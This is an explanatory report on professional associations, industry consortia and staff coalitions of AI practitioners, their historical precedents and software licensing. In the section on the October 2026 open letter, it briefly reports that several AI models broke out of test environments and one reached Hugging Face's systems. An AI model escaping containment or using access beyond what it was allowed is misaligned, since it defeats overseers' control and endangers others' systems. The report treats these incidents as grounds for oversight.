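# Professional bodies and coalitions of AI practitioners: precedents, membership and independence

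## What bodies of AI practitioners are and which exist

AI practitioners are people who design, train, test, secure or deploy AI systems for a living. Bodies of AI practitioners are organisations through which these people or their employers act together on matters that none of them can settle alone. Some are learned societies with individual members, such as the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), founded in 1947. Others are associations of companies, most only a few years old. The loosest are groups of employees who sign a joint public statement and may never meet.

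Such bodies are needed because a handful of rival companies, known as frontier labs, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models using similar methods. If a tester at one lab finds a prompt that gets its model to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, the same prompt may well work on the other labs' models. The tester can tell a manager, who can have the company's own model fixed, but neither can make the rivals fix theirs. The company also has a reason to keep quiet, since it paid for the discovery and its competitors did not.

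Slowing down is harder still, because a lab that holds a model back for three more months of safety tests loses customers to rivals, which may release something just as dangerous in the meantime. Every lab has grounds to fear that the others will be what economists call free riders, benefiting from its caution without contributing any of their own. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, described similar pressure inside the lab. As Fortune (2026) summarized his criticism, his colleagues fully understood the dangers but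 were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that any other company would be less careful.

An employee who acts alone is also in a weak position. In a 2024 letter that The Hill reported, current and former employees of AI companies complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. They added that ordinary whistleblower protection did not help much because it centres on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them broke no rule. Employees can also be fired. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026); the three accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

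### The main types

A **professional association** has individual members from one occupation. Members pay dues, but many associations earn more from journals and conferences. An association may set a code of conduct, and the harshest penalty for breaking it is usually expulsion. In computing, an expelled member can keep working as before. Examples include ACM, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

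The members of an **industry consortium** are companies, and their fees usually fund it. The Frontier Model Forum, which several frontier labs set up in 2023, is a clear example. Its member firms fund it, and their representatives make up the board that oversees its executive director. It works to identify good safety practice, advance the science behind it and share information between companies, governments and researchers. A consortium can attach conditions to membership, but a company that dislikes them can leave.

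A **multi-stakeholder body** has companies as members alongside civil society groups, academics or governments. The best-known example in AI is the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016. Funding may come from the companies, charitable foundations or both. The wider membership makes it harder for companies to present their own preferences as everyone's, but the body has no more power to compel them than a consortium does.

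The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has features of two of these types. According to the CDAC Network, an affiliated humanitarian group, a steering committee led by the AI researcher Stuart Russell began work in May 2024 to create a global civil-society voice on AI. The association now has more than 2,000 members, as well as affiliated organisations from industry, academia, civil society and policy. Like ACM, it admits individuals, but they need not share an occupation. One of its aims is enforceable rules that go beyond industry self-regulation.

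A **self-regulatory organisation** is a private body that makes and enforces rules for the firms in its own industry, sometimes under a government regulator. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms and is funded by fees and other charges that they pay. Because the law requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, FINRA can fine a firm or bar a person from the trade. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises how it does so.

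OpenAI disclosed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a similar standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs modelled it on FINRA and at first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents,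 and it would certify outside auditors. Nobody has set out its enforcement powers, which is a large gap in the plan. FINRA's penalties are effective because a broker cannot leave FINRA and stay in business, whereas a lab could resign from a purely voluntary Authority on the day it faced a penalty. Unless a law or a binding contract prevents this, the Authority will be a consortium whose rules bind only the labs that choose to stay.

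The remaining types are made up of employees. A **staff coalition** consists of employees of one or more companies who act together without being a recognised union. It often has no dues, offices or formal powers. Its influence comes from publicity and from the employer knowing that signatories could quit. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* fit this definition if "staff" is read broadly, since they include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, July 2026).

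A **union** also consists of employees, who pay dues, but it has a legal standing that a coalition lacks. In the United States, once a majority of the workers in a defined group have chosen a union, federal law requires their employer to bargain with it in good faith over pay, hours and working conditions, though the employer need not agree to anything. The same law gives managers and supervisors no protected right to unionise, so a union could hardly have brought together a chief executive and junior engineers as the July statement did.

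### Licence and certification

How much a professional association can demand of its members depends mostly on whether they need its approval to earn a living. A licence is a legal requirement for practising an occupation. A surgeon who loses one must stop operating, and anyone who operates without one commits an offence. Certification is a voluntary attestation of competence. An employer may insist that a network engineer hold a certificate from an equipment maker or a security institute, but an engineer can legally configure a network without one.

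Certification and licensing can look alike, since both may involve an examination, a fee, a register of names and a procedure for striking people off. But someone who loses only a certificate can still legally practise. Certification can become close to licensing if customers, insurers or courts start to treat it as the minimum. This could happen with the certificate that the planned Standards Authority would give auditors. It would be optional at first, but it would in effect become a licence if a government later accepted audits only from people who held it.

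### Charity and trade association

Most of these bodies are American non-profits that take one of two main forms under section 501(c) of the US tax code. Neither form pays federal income tax on income from its main purpose, and neither may pass profits to insiders.

A 501(c)(3) is a charity in a broad sense that includes scientific and educational organisations. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the organisation may not support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work. ACM, IEEE and the Partnership on AI are all 501(c)(3)s.

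A 501(c)(6) is a business league or trade association that exists to improve conditions in a line of business. It may lobby without limit for that purpose. Donors can't deduct gifts to it as charitable contributions, but companies can generally deduct their dues as a business expense, except for the share that pays for lobbying.

The AI Alliance, a network of more than 200 organisations that favour openly shared AI models, runs both a charity and a trade association. The association sells membership in tiers, and the dues fund policy work and advocacy in Washington. Platinum members get a seat on the committee that steers policy, gold members get a vote to elect it, and silver and start-up members get neither.

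A body's tax status is a much better guide to what it is allowed to do than to what it does. The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) and could lobby, but it says it does not. Tax status does not follow from the type of membership either. The American Medical Association has individual doctors as members, like a learned society, but it is a 501(c)(6) with a large lobbying operation.

### The bodies at the end of 2026

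| Body | Founded | Type | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 1947 | Professional association | Individual computing researchers, professionals and students |
| IEEE | 1963, by merger of two older societies | Professional association | Individual engineers and scientists in electrical, electronic and computing fields |
| AAAI | 1979 | Professional association | Individual AI researchers and students |
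| Partnership on AI | 2016 | Multi-stakeholder body | Companies, civil society groups, universities and media organisations |
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Industry consortium | Developers of frontier models; Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were the founders |
| AI Alliance | 2023 | Industry consortium, with a charity beside it | More than 200 organisations, among them IBM, Meta and Hugging Face |
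| Coalition for Secure AI | 2024 | Industry consortium | Technology and security companies; Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the founders |
| IASEAI | 2024 | Multi-stakeholder body with individual members | More than 2,000 members, plus affiliated organisations |
| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | 2026 | Staff coalition, formed around one statement | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies |
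| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Self-regulatory organisation | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders |

No body in the table can stop a person from building AI or a company from releasing a model. The three associations of individuals are the oldest and developed around university research and general engineering, long before frontier labs existed. The labs' own bodies were all founded in the past ten years.

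### How AI work differs from older professions

The professional bodies of doctors, lawyers and civil engineers depend on conditions that AI practitioners lack, most obviously control over entry. Nobody needs a degree or a licence to train a neural network. In *Will AI Engineering Become a True Profession?*, the software consultant Ambler assessed AI engineering against seven marks of a profession and found it short on nearly all of them. It has no professional body with recognised authority to certify and govern engineers, and no agreed body of knowledge for an examination to test. Universities offer AI credentials, but no such authority validates them. Conduct is left to individuals and their employers.

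Ambler lists the missing body first because it would define and manage the rest. The same essay's history of software points to a different gap, since software engineers already had professional bodies but no law or customer obliged them to join one. ACM, IEEE and their British and Canadian counterparts had for years promoted professional standards that few practitioners adopted. Even the year-2000 date bug, which Ambler had hoped would force change, did not lead governments to act.

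A second difference is that few employers matter. A doctor who falls out with one hospital can usually find another, and most hospitals are not racing each other to build the same thing. Frontier AI workers have only a handful of firms to choose from. Soon after *Pacing the Frontier* was published, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced figures showing that Anthropic employees had supplied 546 signatures, a little under half of the total. These signatories made up 9.8% of the company's 5,567 staff. OpenAI employees had supplied another 350, so two companies accounted for roughly three quarters of the signatures on a statement made on behalf of the frontier industry. Having few workplaces to reach helps organisers, but drawing members from so few also exposes a body to capture, meaning that it serves those it was meant to check.

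Frontier labs give much of their employees' pay in company shares, which usually vest (become the employee's own) in stages over several years. A researcher with unvested shares loses money by leaving and gains when the company's value rises, so a rule that slows the company down may cost that researcher money. Hospital doctors seldom face this conflict of interest when they discipline a colleague.

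The same labour market also gives the most sought-after researchers unusual freedom. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that the most elite receive pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, favourable vesting schedules and wide latitude to speak in public. Researchers who are already rich and whom every rival would hire can object at less risk. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised, and employees told Curi that they had helped to turn the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. It is uncertain how much of that shift they caused. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed it to what the company was seeing in its own technology, and sources close to the companies pointed to political backlash and safety incidents.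 Most practitioners lack this leverage because they have no such offers waiting, and the three dismissals in October showed that it has limits even at OpenAI.

The last difference is that AI systems are taking over part of AI practitioners' own work, which has no close parallel in medicine or law. *Pacing the Frontier* says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research itself. Researchers have leverage over their employers because they are scarce and the labs cannot build better models without them. Each research task that a model completes unaided reduces that leverage a little. Automation also makes licensing harder, because an examination takes years to agree on, and AI systems may by then be doing the work it tests.

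## Scientists' associations that warn and advise

AI researchers' expertise gives them influence outside their companies as well as inside, because legislators drafting AI laws need someone to explain what a model can do. Scientists have long formed associations to use that kind of influence, and the physicists who built the atomic bomb set the pattern. On 30 August 1945, about two weeks after Japan's surrender, staff at the Los Alamos laboratory founded the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. They believed their special knowledge gave them political and social responsibilities beyond those of other citizens, and they wanted a forum for expressing their views with authority.

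A single expert who raises an alarm is easy to dismiss, since a reporter can usually find another who disagrees. Members of an association first compare what they know, which matters when each has seen only part of the work. They argue over a statement until most of them can sign it, then take it to legislators, officials and the press. Readers can assume that sceptical colleagues have already challenged the text, so it carries more weight than one person's opinion. But drafting takes time, and members tend to leave out the points they disagree on, even when those are the most important.

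Nobody has to act on an association's warnings or advice. To have influence, it needs a legislature, funding agency or government that has a decision to make and is willing to listen. Its influence is also hard to measure, because the decision might have been the same without it.

### The atomic scientists and the 1946 Act

In October 1945 Congress received the May-Johnson bill, which would have governed atomic energy in peacetime. The Army supported it, as did President Truman at first. According to the American Physical Society (APS), a commission of military and civilian experts would have controlled every form of atomic energy, and anyone who broke the secrecy rules would have faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that the famous physicists Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, but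 many of their colleagues at Oak Ridge and at Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory did not.

The objectors argued that civilians should control atomic energy and that the secrecy rules would damage research. Groups from the project's sites formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes its Washington headquarters as a small office with one secretary. FAS had large allies, including the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of unions. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown, and that the House Military Affairs Committee, flooded with their protests, had begun to overhaul the bill.

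By the end of the year Truman had withdrawn his support. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute bill on 20 December, and after many amendments it became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a civilian commission in charge. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, fought the bill. According to Atomic Archive, his objections included civilian custody of the weapons. The House passed the bill by 265 votes to 79.

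The case that the scientists caused this change rests on its timing and on the bill's text. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Liminal 1946* (2013), calls them "a formidable lobby" and says that McMahon's proposal resembled something they would have written. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* agrees that the first version of the act represented their views. But Wellerstein also describes McMahon as a first-term senator who saw atomic energy as a quick way to gain public attention. Officials in Truman's budget office also disliked May-Johnson, mainly because its commission would have been too independent of the president. How much the scientists contributed, compared with McMahon's ambition and the budget office's objections, is still a matter of judgement.

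Historians also question whether the two bills differed as sharply as the campaign claimed. The May-Johnson bill also provided for a form of civilian control, and the scientists liked the final Act much less than McMahon's first draft. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained atomic information, and Congress tightened the secrecy provisions. The final Act allowed the death penalty for passing on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States, whereas the maximum prison term under May-Johnson had been ten years. Congress also added a military committee to advise the commission. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied for the Association of Cambridge Scientists, called the result "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*. Two years later Louis Ridenour, who had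 campaigned for McMahon's bill, was furious with the new commission. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, he thought the commissioners were afraid of upsetting the armed forces and the most conservative members of Congress.

Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, writes that the movement wanted some form of international control as well as civilian control. The scientists failed to win international control because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan at the United Nations. In Washington, the scientists had a bill to defeat and a senator looking for a better one, but no one at the United Nations could outvote a superpower. Some accounts focus more on the movement's hopes than on this failure. Eilbert points out that historians working from the University of Chicago's archives have notably stressed the Chicago scientists' efforts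 for peace.

FAS stayed in Washington after the fight. Its newsletter reported that it testified again in 1954, when Congress began revising the Act.

### Pugwash

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death, asking scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. Two years later 22 scientists met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting, and later conferences kept the village's name.

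FAS needed publicity to influence Congress, but Pugwash mostly avoided it. Participants came as private individuals and kept their discussions out of the press, so that a Soviet physicist could try out an idea without committing the Soviet government to it, and an American who advised the White House could report it there.

The talks on banning nuclear tests show how scientists' ideas can reach governments. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to detect secret underground explosions. The Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, whom the Soviet government regarded as spies. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would record tremors without a foreign crew. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy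 a version of the idea, but it did not lead to a treaty. The two sides kept arguing about the number of inspections, and in 1963 they banned tests everywhere except underground, which made the boxes unnecessary.

Scholars disagree about how much scientists influenced Soviet policy on missile defence. From 1964 American scientists argued to their Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overcome them. The Soviet scientists found this strange at first, and so did Premier Alexei Kosygin as late as 1967, yet in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited such defences. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista drew on Soviet archives and interviews in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) to argue that contacts between scientists had helped to change minds. A simpler explanation is that Soviet leaders could see that their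 own system worked badly and that the Americans were starting to build a better one. Both may be true, since a government that already wants to limit missile defences can still use arguments for doing so.

Soviet participants in the Pugwash conferences could travel only with the state's permission, and in 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee portrayed the conferences as an outlet for Soviet propaganda. The suspicion was reasonable, but the participants' ties to the state also made them useful, because a physicist with no access to the Kremlin could not have served as a channel to it. In 1995 Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project and helped found the conferences.

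### The Berg letter and Asilomar

Biologists warned of the possible dangers of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms, before it had hurt anyone. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the work. By 1973 new methods had made such experiments possible in many laboratories. Participants at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the Academy asked Berg to do so.

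In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked biologists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would have put DNA from animal viruses into them. The request had no legal force, but there is no well-known case of a laboratory defying it. The following February about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the pause.

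They agreed to match the safeguards to the estimated risk. Low-risk work needed only careful laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and filtered air. Researchers would also use weakened strains of bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and they would postpone the most dangerous experiments. Agreement was hard to reach. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to drop the restrictions. An evening session at which lawyers explained who would pay if someone got hurt did much to bring the group to agreement.

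The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of America's biomedical research, turned these conclusions into guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories that ignored them could lose their grants. The path from the scientists' statement to a working rule is therefore much easier to trace than in 1946. It is less clear whether the rules prevented any harm. NIH began to relax them within a few years, as evidence grew that the hazards were smaller than feared. Watson took this as proof that the alarm had been a mistake, but it supports what the meeting did at least as well, since nobody could have known in 1974 that the risk was low and NIH loosened the rules as the evidence came in.

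A harsher criticism is that the agenda was too narrow. The organisers set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings and kept to laboratory safety, a subject that molecular biologists could claim as their own. Sheldon Krimsky, in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), and Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), argued that this turned a political question into a technical one and helped biologists keep control of it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists had made public policy alone, both in imposing the pause and in lifting it.

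Berg replied to such criticism in *Nature* in 2008, explaining that the organisers had left ethics out on purpose because the participants had only a few days and could hope to agree on safety. Reporters attended, and their coverage opened the subject to the public. That is a fair defence of the agenda, but it doesn't answer Kennedy's complaint, because reading about a decision is different from taking part in it. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, involved the public directly in 1976. Its council halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents, most of them without scientific training, studied the matter. The panel coped with the technical material and let the research go ahead with some extra precautions, a conclusion most of the biologists could accept.

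Berg also doubted that the method would work again, since by 2008 many more biologists had commercial interests to protect. In the 1970s most researchers in the field worked in universities and public institutes, whereas frontier AI researchers mostly work for companies. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, returned to Asilomar for a conference on AI. Participants drew up 23 principles, which more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers signed. But the companies that would build the most powerful models did not depend on a public agency for funding, so no one could do for these principles what NIH had done for the 1975 rules.

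### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Computing had an association of this kind, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), until 2013, four years before the 2017 conference. It began in 1981 as an email discussion at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, among people who worried that a computer error could start a nuclear war. It became well known for opposing the Strategic Defense Initiative, the shield against Soviet missiles that President Reagan proposed in March 1983.

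While physicists argued about whether the lasers and interceptors would work, CPSR's members concentrated on the missile shield's software, which would have to track thousands of warheads and decoys and assign weapons to them within minutes. Programmers make a large system reliable by using it and fixing the faults that appear, but nobody could use this one under realistic conditions without a nuclear war. Its designers would also have to guess what an attack would look like, and the attacker would try to make them guess wrong. The critics concluded that nobody could have good grounds for trusting the shield before it was needed.

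David Parnas, a leading software engineer, made the best-known version of the argument in 1985, after resigning from a panel that advised the government on the project's computing. That autumn, CPSR helped organise a debate at MIT between Parnas and supporters of the system. The supporters proposed dividing the shield into many loosely connected parts, so that a fault in one would not bring down the rest. Other defenders pointed out that even a leaky shield would make a Soviet attack less attractive. This reply has some force, but a leaky shield would not achieve Reagan's announced goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete.

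The argument clearly reached Congress. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised legislators on science, warned of a significant chance that the system would fail catastrophically when first used in a real war. It is less clear that the argument affected the programme's fate. The government never built Reagan's shield, but the huge costs, a damaging study of beam weapons that physicists published in 1987, and the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 may also explain why. Rebecca Slayton's *Arguments that Count* (2013) credits the computer scientists more narrowly with gaining, over several years, authority comparable to that of the physicists who had long dominated the debate over missile defence.

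CPSR then had to find other causes. Its Washington office took up privacy, and in 1994 it gathered tens of thousands of signatures against the Clipper chip, an encryption device that would have let the government listen in. In the same year the staff who did this work moved to a new organisation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Other specialised groups with paid employees took over more of CPSR's subjects. Once the fear of nuclear war had faded, no single issue held the volunteers together, and membership dwindled. In 2013, shortly before machine learning greatly widened computer professionals' responsibilities, the remaining leaders dissolved the organisation.

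### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

IASEAI is the nearest thing to a successor. Governments met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 for the first AI Safety Summit, but CDAC Network says their momentum towards cooperation then stalled. A year after the summit, Stuart Russell's steering committee incorporated IASEAI as a non-profit. A council develops its policies and guides its work in research, policy, education and community-building. The community-building committee includes Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and the heads of several civil society groups. Helen McElhinney, who runs CDAC Network, is also a member and chairs a working group on people's right to know when AI is shaping decisions about them.

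IASEAI held its first conference in February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer and Nobel laureate, gave a keynote by video link, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*. The meeting closed with a ten-point call to action for binding safety standards, cooperation between countries and more public money for research. It was well timed, because political leaders were about to gather in the same city for the AI Action Summit. But the United States and Britain refused to sign that summit's pledges, and Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "strangle" AI. The conference's weakness was that it mainly brought together people already committed to AI safety, as the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that sent someone to it, observed in *IASEAI '25*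 (2025). The group urged them to engage with sceptics of regulation.

The second conference drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries to UNESCO's Paris headquarters, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* (2026). Forbes called it the most important meeting on AI governance of 2026, but acknowledged that most business leaders had never heard of it. Much of the programme was research and policy analysis. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* lists Marc Rotenberg, who once ran CPSR's Washington office, as a speaker on trends in AI governance.

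IASEAI is very young and has so far mostly produced position papers, conferences and working groups. It is hard to point to a law or company practice that it has changed. FAS succeeded within a year of its founding because Congress was already writing a law and had almost nobody else to ask. IASEAI works on many laws in many countries at once, and legislators there can also get technical advice from AI companies.

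AI scientists have also tried something close to Pugwash. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces a joint statement in which Chinese and Western researchers asked governments to register models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Because they published it, the statement was as much a public appeal as a private channel. Its value as a channel depends on whether officials in Beijing will listen to the Chinese participants and officials in Washington to the others, which is hard for outsiders to check.

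### The October 2026 call

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter asking for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. In the preceding months, several models had broken out of their test environments, and one from OpenAI had got into Hugging Face's systems. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told BetaKit that the drafters had first talked to people in the AI and security communities (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

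The proposed body would set common standards for containment, meaning the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. Developers would report every security incident in which containment failed, and the body would eventually publish the reports. The signatories also wanted developers to cut new models off from outside networks at first and to accept independent oversight. They asked organisations that build or test such models to adopt strict containment at once, without waiting for a treaty. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes the body's functions as setting standards and keeping a registry, despite the word "enforce" in the headline. A body with only those powers could not stop a company, though it could embarrass one.

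A month earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed an accord with the White House on voluntary safety measures, with no formal way to enforce it. The letter's signatories argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures rather than signs of an existential threat. This objection is weaker than it looks because the letter's main requests would also make sense for engineering failures. Airlines, for example, report faults even though aircraft are not a threat to humanity. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had given a more practical reason for doubt a few days earlier, when she told Reuters that the EU's existing AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

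Crediting the letter with later changes requires checking whether they were proposed before it. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and the release of models and collect incident reports. If such a board is created, the scientists will have supported an existing idea, much as FAS supported a senator who wanted a bill of his own.

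The call also followed many similar ones. In September 2025 Hinton, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the former Irish president Mary Robinson were among those asking governments to agree on "red lines" for AI. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* remarked that such appeals increasingly felt like "experts screaming into the void". One reason may be that work on a letter stops once people have signed it. FAS, by contrast, kept an office in Washington while Congress amended McMahon's bill line by line, and Berg's group had planned a conference before it published its request. Staff at the AI companies have also written open letters, including *Pacing the Frontier*. These have the same limit unless someone continues the work after the signing.

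### People who handle harm on online platforms

Most of the scientists in these episodes could describe the danger using published research or work they controlled, but employees of technology companies often know of harms only through confidential data. The industry uses the terms "trust and safety" and "integrity work" for dealing with fraud, abuse and disinformation on online platforms. Two associations of people in this field have handled the problem of confidentiality in different ways.

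Sahar Massachi and Jeff Allen, who had both done integrity work at Facebook, launched the Integrity Institute in 2021. Its members are individuals with experience of this work at many companies, and they advise legislators, journalists and the platforms. They cannot reveal their employers' secrets, but they can explain which questions to ask and how a ranking system tends to reward false or inflammatory posts. In 2022 the institute also studied the platforms with a method that anyone could repeat without inside access. It took posts that fact-checkers had found false and compared each one's engagement with the account's usual level. A high ratio suggested that the platform was helping falsehoods to spread. The ratios were highest on Twitter and TikTok.

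The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), founded in 2020 with backing from large technology companies, also has individual members, but it concentrates on their careers and puts little outside pressure on companies. It publishes a curriculum, advertises jobs and runs an annual conference, TrustCon, where people from rival platforms compare methods. These activities help people learn the work and find colleagues who understand it, which matters a lot in a job that can involve looking at violent or abusive material all day.

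AI practitioners could copy either model. The Integrity Institute's is closer to FAS, and its main lesson is that employees can help legislators without leaking anything, because few people outside the companies have even a general knowledge of how such systems fail. The institute's influence is hard to trace, because legislative aides who ask platforms better questions after a briefing rarely mention who suggested them.

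## Codes of conduct and licences for individual engineers

Advising legislators takes months or years, which is too slow to help an engineer whose manager wants to release an unsafe system within days. A doctor or civil engineer told to do something unsafe can reply that obeying would put their licence at risk, and some lawyers and engineers want AI engineers to be able to say the same. This idea can be judged partly by computing's experience with codes of conduct, which its learned societies have had for decades, and with the licensing exam for software engineers that the United States had from 2013 to 2019.

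### How a licence works in medicine and engineering

Entry to a licensed profession usually starts with a degree from an externally accredited programme. For American engineers, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) promotes a model law that sets out the remaining steps. According to *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* in Communications of the ACM, a candidate sits an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering, works for four years, passes a second exam on professional practice and collects recommendations from licensed engineers. The state then grants the title of Professional Engineer (PE). Doctors complete medical school, national exams and supervised hospital work before a state board will license them.

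Licensed professionals owe a duty to members of the public who never hired them. Engineering codes rank public safety above the wishes of a client or employer. Anyone who thinks a doctor or engineer has broken the rules can complain to the state board, which investigates and may hold a formal hearing. In New York, the penalties for doctors include a reprimand, a fine, limits on the work they may do, suspension, and loss of the licence.

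In 1981 two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed, killing 114 people. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma writes in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) that the lead engineer argued each engineer was responsible only for his own part of the design. The American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. The society could only suspend him from membership, but Missouri's licensing board took away his licence and a colleague's.

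Most of these steps give an engineer no power over an employer. A degree and an exam show competence, and a manager can easily overrule a duty that no one enforces. An engineer gains the power to refuse when a project cannot legally go ahead without a licensed person's approval and someone other than the employer can take the licence away. The developer of a public building, for example, must file drawings sealed by a PE. If the PE refuses to seal an unsafe design, the developer can fire that engineer but must then find another, who would also risk losing their licence by sealing it. Sharma gives a medical equivalent, where a hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients a day if that would mean committing malpractice.

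Without the first rule, a licence gives much less leverage. Nearly every American state lets engineers work for a company without a licence, as long as they do not offer their services directly to the public or sign documents that the state requires. In 2001 about 40% of civil engineers had a licence, but only 10% of electrical engineers did. If a manufacturer orders an unlicensed electrical engineer to do something dangerous, the engineer is in much the same position as a programmer.

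The last step can also be weak. Sharma, who favours licensing, concedes that state medical boards are short of staff and money and tolerate a lot of poor care.

### The American software licence

Since 1937, Texas has required a licence to use "engineer" as a professional title. In June 1998 the state's engineering board added software engineering to the fields it licensed, as Communications of the ACM reported. The board asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help decide what an exam should cover. The two societies seemed the right ones to ask, since they had been working together since 1993 to establish software engineering as a profession.

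They disagreed about the request. ACM's governing council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing as "premature" and unlikely to make software more reliable. ACM stayed on the joint committee until June 2000, when it withdrew because it thought that helping Texas had become the committee's main business. It gave two reasons for opposing the licence in Communications of the ACM. First, the only legal route was to become a Professional Engineer, and the exams for that tested subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics that software engineers do not need. Second, ACM feared that the public would read a licence as a promise that its holder could produce dependable software, when nobody in the field knew enough to promise that.

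A task force led by two specialists in software safety, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, concluded unanimously that licensing the engineers who write safety-critical software would not protect the public. Almost all such engineers worked for companies or the government, so the usual exemption from licensing would cover them. Two professors at Rice University similarly observed in Communications of the ACM that companies write most software, whereas individual civil engineers and small firms often sell their services directly.

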